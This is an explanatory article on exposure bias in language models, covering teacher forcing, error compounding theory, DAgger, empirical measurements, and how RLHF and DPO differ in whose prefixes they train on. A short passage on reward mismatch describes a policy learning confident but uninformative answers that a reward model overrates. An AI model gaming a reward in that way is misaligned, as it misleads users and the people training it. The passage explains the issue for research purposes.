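# Lessons from exposure bias research for preference-based alignment

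## What are exposure bias and preference tuning?

Exposure bias is a mismatch between how a language model learns and how it later generates text. During training, the model learns to continue text written by people, but in use it continues its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers use the term for both the mismatch and the errors they attribute to it.

Preference tuning is a later stage of training. People, or other models in their place, choose the better of two responses, and developers then adjust the model to make responses like the preferred ones more probable. Its best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatGPT and Claude among the assistants aligned with RLHF.

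Exposure bias is the older subject, with founding papers from around 2010 to 2015 on game-playing programs, translation and image captions. These papers are relevant to preference tuning because its methods differ on the same issue the papers address. Some methods train a model on text it has just produced, while others train it on a fixed set of responses.

### Next-token prediction and teacher forcing

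A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens already written, called the prefix, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again on the longer prefix. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

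$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the prefix before position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where it stands for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A language model is a policy because it chooses the next token (the action) given the prefix (the situation).

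Training adjusts $\theta$ to make existing text probable. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, write the loss in a way that brings out where the prefixes come from:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t})$$

The stars mark tokens from the training data. Each term is small when the model gave the true next token a high probability and large when it did not. For example, the term is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Both the target and the prefix are starred, so the prefix at position $t+1$ contains the data's token for position $t$, regardless of what the model would have written there. This practice is called teacher forcing.

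Suppose the training text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which". The loss penalizes a model for favoring "Sydney" at that one position, but the model still makes its next prediction from the text with "Canberra". When the model generates text on its own and produces "Sydney", it has to continue from "The capital of Australia is Sydney, which". Sensible training text rarely contains that prefix, and the loss didn't measure how the model continues from it.

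Developers have good reasons to accept this. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) explain in *Controllable AI* that teacher forcing makes every prefix available in advance, so a computer can process all positions of a text at once, and that the training signal stays stable. The opposite policy, free running, feeds the model its own tokens throughout. Early in training those tokens are close to random, which makes the signal extremely noisy. Amo Alonso and Pavone also cite an old result from control engineering. When engineers fit a model of a machine to data recorded without feedback, the model can have small prediction errors and still be arbitrarily poor inside a feedback loop. Text generation is a feedback loop, since each output becomes part of the next input.

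### The two faults that Ranzato and colleagues named

The term "exposure bias" comes from *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Facebook's AI laboratory on summarization, translation and image captioning. The concern predates the term, and Ranzato and colleagues credit a 2009 paper by Daumé and colleagues with first proposing that a model should use its own predictions during training. The 2015 paper's other contribution was to distinguish clearly between two faults in the usual training procedure.

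One is the fault just described, a *prefix mismatch* in which the model is trained on prefixes from the data but must continue its own prefixes in use. Ranzato and colleagues use the name exposure bias only for this one.

The other is an *objective mismatch*. The training loss scores one word at a time, but people who use a translation care about its overall quality. The loss gives a poor score to a faithful translation in different words and a good score to one that reverses the meaning by dropping a single "not". Researchers at the time measured overall quality with metrics such as BLEU, which counts how many short runs of words an output shares with a reference translation. Training directly for BLEU was hard because the metric is not differentiable (small changes in the parameters give no usable slope to follow) and because finding the best-scoring output means searching a huge number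 of combinations.

The two faults are independent, so a method can repair one and leave the other. Scheduled sampling, a method from the same year, mixes the model's own words into the training prefixes but keeps the per-word loss. Scoring whole texts from a fixed collection would change the objective but leave the prefixes as they were. Ranzato and colleagues' method, MIXER, tries to repair both faults.

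Both faults differ from what Ranzato and colleagues call search error. A program that picks the most likely word at every step can miss the most likely sentence, because a less likely word may be followed by much more likely ones. This error comes from how the program uses the model's probabilities, so it would occur even if those probabilities were perfect.

Developers still use teacher forcing in pretraining, where the model learns from a massive general corpus, and in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where they continue with the same loss on example responses. Shen and colleagues argue that exposure bias is a central weakness of SFT because the model trains only on correct prefixes and so never learns to recover from a wrong one. They wrote a position paper, and researchers have disputed since 2015 how much harm exposure bias does.

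### How errors compound

The theory of exposure bias comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. Next-token prediction is a special case in which the expert is the author of the training text and each token is an action.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed why small error rates can be misleading here. Let the task take $T$ steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let the learner make a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ in situations that the expert would have reached. Then the learner's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

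$$T^2 \varepsilon$$

The probability that the learner leaves the expert's path at some point is at most $T\varepsilon$. Once off the path, the learner is in situations where its training error guarantees nothing, so in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, making up to $T$ mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most $T\varepsilon \cdot T = T^2\varepsilon$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, a learner that copies the expert correctly 99 times in 100 would make one mistake per run on average if someone returned it to the expert's path after each step. Without that correction, the bound allows up to $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$ mistakes, or one at every step, so at these values it rules out nothing.

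A worst case may be far from the typical one, but this growth is not an artifact of loose mathematics. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

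The formula fits a sequence of zeros and ones in which each output depends on the one before. One slip therefore makes the later outputs wrong until a second slip flips them back. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the formula gives about 29 mistakes, which is well short of 100 but about 29 times the number expected from the error rate on correct prefixes.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It runs in rounds:

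1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy to copy those records.
2. Let the learned policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each of those situations with the move the expert would make there.
4. Add the new labels to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole, and return to step 2.

The final policy is the one that does best in validation. The expert now supplies the right move for situations that arose from the learner's mistakes, instead of demonstrating only good runs. Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and reading handwritten words. It beat the earlier methods in both games.

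The matching guarantee needs one more quantity. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong move can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. A policy that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ *in the situations it reaches itself* then exceeds the expert's cost by at most

$$u T \varepsilon$$

and DAgger comes within a constant of this after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. With the same figures as before, $uT\varepsilon$ is $u \times 1$: about one wrong step, times a constant.

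That result depends on two conditions. The first is that mistakes must be recoverable. If an expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is a small number that does not depend on the length of the task. If one wrong move ruins everything after it, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. In text, a competent writer can recover from a clumsy clause before the sentence ends, but can't rescue a one-line answer whose only number is wrong. The second condition is that the learner must be capable of learning from the labels DAgger provides. In the first bound, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the expert's path, but in the second it is the error rate on the learner's own path, where the situations may be stranger and harder.

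DAgger was also hard to apply to text in 2015. It needs an expert who can give the right next move in any situation, and Ranzato and colleagues judged it generally intractable to compute the best next word after an arbitrary string of model-written words. A strong language model can now act as that expert for a weaker one. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces this practice back to DAgger and warns that a capable teacher model can give misleading guidance when it has to continue from a student's erroneous prefix.

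Recent theory has complicated the picture. The bounds above count wrong moves, whereas language models minimize the log loss, which behaves better. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, set out the favorable case. Suppose one of the models under consideration reproduces the source of the data exactly. Then, with $n$ training sequences, next-token prediction finds a model whose distribution over *whole sequences* satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

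$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2 \log(|\Pi| / \delta)}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models and $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The sequence length appears nowhere. The distance also caps the loss of quality: on any score that runs from 0 to 1, the learned model's average falls short of the source's by at most $D_H$. So under these conditions teacher forcing alone is enough, and errors need not compound at all.

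The problem returns when no candidate model matches the source exactly, which theorists call misspecification. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that next-token prediction can then produce a model whose squared distance from the source exceeds the best candidate's by a factor proportional to the length $H$. They also prove that no loss built as a sum over tokens avoids this, including the losses in DAgger-style interactive methods.

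Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give an example of the mechanism. A model with a single parameter must produce strings of $H$ zeros and ones. In nearly all contexts the right output is a series of fair coin flips, but in one context out of every $H$ it is all ones. Setting the parameter to zero gets the coin flips exactly right and fails only in the rare context, for an error of order $1/H$. But log loss adds up over tokens. The rare context has probability $1/H$ and contributes $H$ badly predicted tokens, so its expected contribution to the loss is constant, which is enough to move the parameter to the far end of its range. There the model produces slightly too many ones at every position in the common contexts, and over $H$ positions the error becomes large. For a class of simple models, Jiang and colleagues found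 an efficient learning algorithm that cuts the factor from $H$ to $\sqrt{H}$. They also proved, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, that no efficient algorithm that returns a model from the class can do better at every model size.

The mechanism in this example doesn't involve the model's own prefixes. Errors that grow with length can equally come from a model that is too limited for its data and a loss that misallocates the model's capacity, so they are not by themselves evidence of a prefix mismatch.

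### Learning from preferences

Preference tuning starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The standard steps became widely known through *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI first trained the model on demonstrations, then collected people's comparisons between model outputs, then used those comparisons for reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the mathematics.

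The SFT model produces two responses to a prompt $x$, and a person picks the better one. Call the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. To turn such choices into a numerical score, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden quality $r(x, y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response over another depends only on the difference:

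$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so only the differences between scores matter.

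In RLHF, developers fit a separate network, the reward model $r_\phi$, to the recorded choices. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average, here over the recorded pairs. Then they train the policy to maximize

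$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from the policy being trained. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually the SFT model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model needs 0.23 points of extra reward to offset the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty preserves variety in the responses, prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers, and keeps it near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

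Picking a token is a discrete choice, so gradients can't pass through it, and developers use reinforcement learning instead. In the simplest version, as described by Amo Alonso and Pavone, the training program samples a complete response, computes its reward minus the penalty, and shifts the probabilities of all its tokens in proportion to that one number. The judge grades only the finished response, so no token has its own target and the grade doesn't show which step was at fault. This differs greatly from DAgger, in which an expert supplies the correct move at every step.

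DPO reaches the same objective by another road. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the expression above has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

It reweights the reference model in favor of high-reward responses. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and since it is a sum over every possible response, computing it is impractical. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

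$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss for the policy itself, with no separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

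where $g_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response, or lowered it if the number is negative.

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the bracket inside $\sigma$ is zero and the loss on every pair is 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$ as before, the loss on a pair falls to 0.626 if the preferred response becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable. It falls to the same value if the preferred response becomes half as probable and the rejected one drops to an eighth of its initial probability, because the loss depends only on how much the preferred response's probability has changed relative to the rejected one's.

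Each $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ in the DPO loss is a sum over tokens, and each token's prefix comes from the stored response. DPO resembles teacher forcing in this respect. It raises token probabilities along one recorded text and lowers them along another. Rafailov and colleagues list avoiding sampling during training as one of the method's advantages, because sampling is slow.

### Whose prefixes, and whose judgment

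Data are *on-policy* when they consist of responses sampled from the model now in training, and *off-policy* when they come from any other source, such as a person, another model or an earlier version of the same model. Song and Zheng distinguish off-policy data from *offline* learning, which uses a fixed collection of data, though the two often occur together. A batch of responses may be on-policy when a developer samples it and become off-policy as training changes the model. Rescoring the old responses updates the judgments, but the prefixes still come from the earlier model.

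The original form of DPO is offline. In Rafailov and colleagues' method, the reference model generates the pairs, people label them once, and training uses that fixed set. Many developers skip the first step and reuse public preference data that another model generated. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes the resulting gap in much the same terms as the older literature on exposure bias: the policy learns from the reference model's text but must later act on text it generated itself.

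Online DPO uses the same loss as DPO but trains on preferences between responses sampled from the current model. *SAIL* (2026), a paper on image generators, summarizes the version that Guo and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024. The current model generates two responses, another language model chooses between them, and the current model trains on the result. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) notes that repeating this in every round keeps the preference data close to the policy being trained.

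| Method | Whose prefixes the model trains on | Who judges, and when |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Those of the example responses, by people or other models | Nobody; the next token of the example is the target |
| RLHF | The policy's own, sampled during training | A reward model, fitted beforehand to people's comparisons |
| Offline DPO | Those of stored pairs, from the reference model or another source | People or an AI annotator, once, before training |
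| Online DPO | The policy's own, sampled during training | An annotator, often another language model, during training |

The last three methods all judge complete responses, so they address the objective mismatch, at least in form. They differ in the prefixes they train on. Offline DPO depends heavily on *coverage*, the extent to which the training responses include those the tuned model may produce. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), DPO can generalize poorly when the preference data has limited coverage, while RLHF can use its reward model to score responses missing from the data.

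Preference tuning with a reward model introduces a gap that Ranzato and colleagues did not have to consider. BLEU is a fixed formula that applies to any output in the same way. A reward model is a learned approximation, fitted to comparisons between particular responses, usually the SFT model's. As training proceeds, the policy produces other kinds of responses, which the reward model must also score. The difference between the responses a reward model was trained on and those it must now score is a *reward mismatch*.

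Suppose that when two of the SFT model's responses are compared, the more confident one is usually also better informed. A reward model can then predict people's choices well by scoring confidence. The policy may learn to write confident but uninformative responses, which were too rare in the comparisons for the reward model to learn to score them lower. Training on the policy's own prefixes does not prevent this, since RLHF finds such responses by sampling from the policy and then reinforces them. The KL penalty is partly meant to limit how far this goes.

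Offline DPO has no separate reward model, but the gap remains. Its implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is defined for every response the model could write, but the training pairs constrain it only on the responses they contain. In online DPO, whether the gap remains depends on the annotator. A person who reads each new pair doesn't rely on old comparisons that can become outdated, while a reward model fitted to the SFT model's responses has the same weakness as in RLHF.

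## How much harm does exposure bias do?

SFT and offline DPO train a model on prefixes that the current model did not write. The harm depends on how much worse the model continues its own text than real text. Researchers proposed remedies for several years before they carefully measured that difference, and their measurements range from about 1% to a doubling of the error rate.

Long texts contain more mistakes than short ones even if exposure bias does no harm at all. Suppose a model gets each step right with the same probability $p$, whatever happened earlier. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate the number of steps after which its chance of a faultless run has fallen to $s$:

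$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If a model gets each step right with probability $p = 0.99$, half of all runs contain a mistake by step 69. With $p = 0.999$, half do by step 693. Exposure bias is the further claim that $p$ falls once the prefix contains mistakes. To measure it, an experiment has to separate mistakes that accumulate at a constant $p$ from mistakes caused by earlier ones.

### Real prefixes against the model's own

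In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019, revised 2021), He, Zhang and colleagues started from the prediction that if having to continue its own text makes a model write worse, it should write better when given real text to continue. They tested models trained on Wikipedia articles by teacher forcing, mainly a 16-layer transformer, the type of network behind most current language models.

Each trial began with 20 tokens from a real article. Then came a prefix of 20 to 100 tokens, which was either real text or the model's own, and the model wrote 20 more tokens after it. The measure EB-M compares the quality or diversity of those last 20 tokens:

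$$\text{EB-M} = \frac{\text{score after real prefixes}}{\text{score after the model's own prefixes}}$$

The scores are standard metrics such as BLEU, with thousands of unseen passages as references. A value of 1.05 would mean that real prefixes raised the score by 5%. The M stands for "marginal" because the score is based on the continuation alone, regardless of whether it fits the prefix.

A second measure, EB-C (C for "conditional"), covers the fit. It takes the model's probabilities for the next token, $P_M$, and the probabilities $P_D$ with which the source of the data would continue the same prefix, and averages the distance $d$ between them:

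$$\text{EB-C} = \frac{\text{average } d(P_M, P_D) \text{ on the model's own prefixes}}{\text{average } d(P_M, P_D) \text{ on real prefixes}}$$

Nobody knows the true next-token probabilities of Wikipedia, so He et al. used a 16-layer model as an artificial source and trained a 4-layer model on text it generated. They also fed in real prefixes with the words shuffled to check that both measures could detect a bad prefix.

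| Prefix compared with a real one | EB-M | EB-C |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.998 to 1.010 | 1.000 to 1.027 |
| Real, with the words shuffled | 1.06 to 1.11 | 1.87 to 1.93 |

The model did between 0 and about 3% worse when continuing its own prefixes than when continuing real ones. The loss did not generally grow with prefix length, although one diversity score rose from 1.002 at 20 tokens to 1.010 at 100. Human ratings showed a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 5, raters gave continuations of 60-token prefixes 3.61 for quality when the prefix was real and 3.59 when the model had written it. For consistency with the prefix, the ratings were 3.93 and 3.80, a gap of about 3% that was no wider at 60 tokens than at 20.

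He and colleagues then let the model write for a while after a shuffled or corrupted prefix before measuring. The loss shrank as the model wrote more before the measurement. They call this *self-recovery* and suggest that it offsets the harm from the model's own mistakes. The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound instead assumes that a learner gets every step wrong after leaving the expert's path.

They also built a toy model to see what would produce a high EB-C. Each real text has two letters, each A or B with equal probability. The model generates A first 90% of the time, and after an A it generates another A 90% of the time, but after a B its probabilities are exactly right. Its error is therefore 0.4 after A and zero after B. The average error is 0.2 on real texts, half of which begin with A, and 0.36 on the model's own texts, 90% of which begin with A, so the EB-C is 0.36/0.2 = 1.8. This model's errors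 are largest after the prefix it generates most often. Teacher forcing tends to produce the opposite pattern, because a prefix that is common in the data gets more training and also becomes common in the output.

This is good evidence about whether a model returns to ordinary-looking text after an error, but little evidence about whether that text is true or relevant. A model that has written "The capital of Australia is Sydney" can continue with fluent sentences about Sydney, and EB-M would not detect the error. Neither would EB-C, because it compares the model's continuation with how the source would continue the same false prefix. He and colleagues point out that a model that ignored its prefix entirely would pass their tests, and they limit their conclusion to open-ended writing.

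### Translation outside the training domain

Relevance is easier to check in translation because there is a source sentence to compare with. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German-to-English models on medical texts, then tested them on other medical texts and on unfamiliar material from IT, law, the Koran and subtitles. Bilingual raters counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but had nothing to do with the source. One German sentence about not listening to deniers came out as "Do not drive or use machines." The raters found hallucinations in 1–2% of translations of medical texts and 33–35% of translations from the unfamiliar domains.

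To see whether prefixes were involved, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of correct translations and to those of random medical sentences of the same length. In the unfamiliar domains, the correct translation's tokens were clearly more probable only at the start. After the first few tokens, the two were about equally probable, because the model relied more on the English words already written than on the German sentence. A wrong beginning therefore did almost nothing to make the rest of a wrong translation less probable. On medical texts, the correct translation had a much larger advantage at the first few tokens. The model had a similar weakness there, but it rarely made the initial mistake that would lead to a wrong translation.

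The same pattern explains why widening a beam search can increase hallucinations. Beam search keeps several partial translations and extends the most probable ones. When Wang and Sennrich raised the number of candidates from 1 to 50, hallucinations rose from 27% to 39%, although a wider search should help. A wider search keeps more bad beginnings through the first few tokens, after which the model no longer penalizes them.

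He et al. had also tested a translation model on familiar material and found that it recovered. When they forced it to begin with the random words "still take open", it ended the sentence with "as the judge saw me", which matches the German source. The two results are compatible, because a model can use the source sentence to recover in a domain it has learned well but gets little help from it in an unfamiliar one.

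Wang and Sennrich next trained their models further with minimum risk training, which samples candidate translations from the model itself and makes those with high BLEU more probable. Hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% of translations in the unfamiliar domains for one model and from 33% to 26% for another, while BLEU on medical texts stayed within 0.1 points. This shows that a method can be worth using even if it barely changes scores on the standard test set. The result is weaker evidence about what causes the hallucinations, since minimum risk training changes both the objective and the prefixes, and either change could have produced the improvement.

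### Accumulated error

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached a conclusion opposite to that of He and colleagues, on the same kind of text. They took the theory of imitation learning as their guide and compared a model with an "oracle", a stand-in for the ideal writer. At each position, the error is the KL divergence between the oracle's next-token probabilities and the model's. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error per token on the oracle's prefixes, and $R(l)$ the total over $l$ tokens on the model's own prefixes. If mistakes only added up, $R(l)$ would equal $l\varepsilon$. The excess error is the percentage by which it is larger:

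$$\text{excess error} = \frac{R(l) - l\varepsilon}{l\varepsilon} \times 100$$

The model was the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, and the oracle was a GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia. The model wrote passages of up to 512 tokens from 50-token openings. Its excess error grew almost in proportion to length, so the total error grew nearly quadratically, as the theory allows. The excess was 39% with plain sampling, 61% when the model always took the most probable token, and 70% with beam search.

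The curve has the predicted shape, but these figures are less alarming than "nearly quadratic" suggests. If the worst case held over 512 tokens, the excess would be 51,100%. The model is far closer to one whose mistakes merely add up than to one that never recovers from a mistake.

Even so, 39% is a long way from the 1–3% of He and colleagues, who also used plain sampling. Several differences between the studies push in the same direction:

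- **Length.** Arora and colleagues followed the text for up to 512 tokens, He and colleagues for at most 140.
- **The measure of distance.** KL divergence has no upper limit, while the distances in EB-C do. Suppose the oracle gives a token a probability of 0.5. If the model's probability for it drops from 0.001 to 0.000001, that token's contribution to the KL divergence rises by about 3.5, and the distances in EB-C hardly change. A few very bad positions can therefore dominate one measure and barely affect the other.
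- **The judge.** GPT-2 had no extra training on Wikipedia and the oracle had. As its text drifts from Wikipedia's style, the two may disagree more for that reason alone. The oracle also has to judge prefixes unlike those it learned from, where its own probabilities are less trustworthy.

The results for picking the most probable token and for beam search should be discounted further, because both methods tend to produce text that the model rates as highly probable but that random sampling rarely produces, such as one sentence repeated over and over. When the program always picked the most probable token, 90% of four-token runs were repeats, compared with 19% under plain sampling and 3% in the human text. Part of the excess repetition therefore comes from how the program picks tokens, though it still matters to anyone who generates text this way.

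Developers often judge a model by its perplexity, which rises with its average loss on real text. Arora and colleagues' most useful finding may be that a developer who watches only this loss would not see exposure bias, even if it were severe. The logarithm of perplexity correlated almost perfectly with the per-token error on real prefixes (0.9997) but poorly with the error on the model's own prefixes (0.40).

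*DistillLens* (2026) applies a version of the measure to distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. The teacher serves as the oracle, which removes one of the objections above because the student is supposed to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

### Where the gap is large

Exposure bias clearly does harm in speech enhancement. In *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025) trained models to turn noisy recordings into clean ones. Their system converts sound into tokens, and a model then generates the clean tokens one time step at a time. To check intelligibility, they transcribed the output and counted how many words differed from a transcript of the clean recording. The table gives this word error rate when the model received the true clean tokens as its prefix, when it received its own earlier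 output instead, and when it received its own output after a final stage of training without teacher forcing.

| Type of audio token | True prefixes | Own prefixes | Own prefixes, after the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 18.3 | 37.5 | 24.0 |
| DAC | 27.3 | 56.0 | 31.7 |
| WavLM | 20.8 | 27.7 | 22.8 |

With EnCodec and DAC, the error rate doubles when the model has to rely on its own output. Della Libera and colleagues attribute this to the four tokens that each time step needs. The model predicts them in parallel, so each step has four chances of an error. If each token were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, 34% of steps would contain at least one wrong token. WavLM uses one token per step, and its gap is much smaller.

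Part of the gap is an artifact, for a reason He and colleagues had warned about. In open-ended writing, the true prefix reveals little about what comes next. But when a task has one correct output, the true prefix reveals part of the answer, so a model that receives it looks better than any model could in use. The last column avoids this because it compares two models that continue their own output. The final stage, which lasted only five passes through the data, closed 70% of the gap for EnCodec and 85% for DAC, so most of the gap was avoidable.

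Diffusion language models show a similar pattern. They start from a fully masked response and fill in the blanks over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *MemDLM* (2026) compares such a model's loss when the visible tokens come from the true response with its loss when the model has filled them in itself. The ratio between the two losses rises steeply during generation. The warning about true prefixes applies here too, since the true tokens help reveal the missing ones.

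### What theory predicts about length

In the favorable case from the first section, where one of the candidate models matches the source exactly, teacher forcing has no penalty for length. This result comes from *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), and the argument behind it explains how small error rates can stay small.

Take an expert who always makes the same move in the same situation. Let the expert act, and ask at every step what the learner would have done. Then let the learner act, and ask what the expert would have done. In each case, consider the probability that the two disagree at least once during the run. Up to the first disagreement the two runs are identical, so this probability is the same whoever is in control. An error measured on the expert's prefixes is then also the error on the learner's, provided that one counts whole runs with a disagreement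 in them instead of single wrong moves. Log loss suits this way of counting because its sum over the tokens of a text is the negative log-probability of the whole text. With $n$ demonstrations and a total reward between 0 and $R$, the learner's shortfall is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is again the number of candidate models. If each step can earn up to one point, $R$ grows with length and so does the bound, but only in proportion and no longer quadratically. The result also assumes that the model uses the same parameters at every position, as transformers do.

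People do not always continue a text the same way. For an expert who chooses at random among several good options, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, in which the shortfall shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it can take four times as much data instead of twice as much. They also prove that for some sets of candidate models, interactive methods such as DAgger cannot improve on these rates, even when mistakes are easy to recover from.

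Interacting with the expert can still help in some cases. In one of their examples, the expert's first move follows a very complicated pattern, but any wrong first move is easy to correct at the second step. A learner that can ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches only has to learn the correction, so it needs far fewer examples than a learner with only recorded demonstrations, which has to learn the pattern.

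In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not noticeably increase the learner's shortfall. But when Foster and colleagues trained transformers on a small language task, closing a string of brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with the length of the string. They attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex network. The candidate set must then be larger too, which raises the bound.

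A real language model may be unable to match its source exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues give two common reasons. No model has the capacity to represent all the text on the internet exactly, and developers often distill a strong teacher into a weaker student. The error can then grow with text length again. If the best candidate has a squared distance of 0.001 from the source, next-token prediction can produce a model with a squared distance of around 0.5 on texts of 500 tokens, which is large on a scale that ends at 2. The training data contain enough information to avoid this. A known statistical method keeps the error within a constant multiple of the best candidate's at any length, but it requires an optimization too demanding for practical use. Log loss still keeps its guarantee if the best candidate never gives far too little probability to texts that the source produces.

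This theory helps to reconcile the measurements. The 4-layer model of He and colleagues was a poor copy of its source, with a perplexity of 84 on Wikipedia text compared with the source's 24, but its EB-C stayed below 1.03. A model can be about equally wrong on every prefix, whether the prefix comes from real text or from the model itself. Its errors then add up over a long text, and better prefixes would not help.

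### Errors in the context of recent models

The studies of written text above used models that are tiny by current standards. Sinha and colleagues studied the question in models from 2025, using a task that needs almost no skill. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. To test the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

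With an error-free history, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, their accuracy fell, and larger models were no less susceptible. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it is a side effect of models' useful ability to continue patterns. This ability extends to patterns of errors, and larger models are better at finding patterns.

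Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Qwen3 models in this "thinking" mode kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have shifted these models from continuing the text toward succeeding at the task. Their earlier reasoning also disappears from the conversation after each turn, so they start afresh. The experiment can't separate the two, although deleting the history also helped models without the thinking mode.

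Later work shows that reasoning does not always prevent this harm. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu et al., 2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, coding and puzzles, along with one or two incorrect solutions, and instructed them to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On ten fairly hard problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, one wrong solution reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%. Stronger models lost less. GPT-5 fell from 89% to 88% on that set and from 88% to 82% on the 2025 set.

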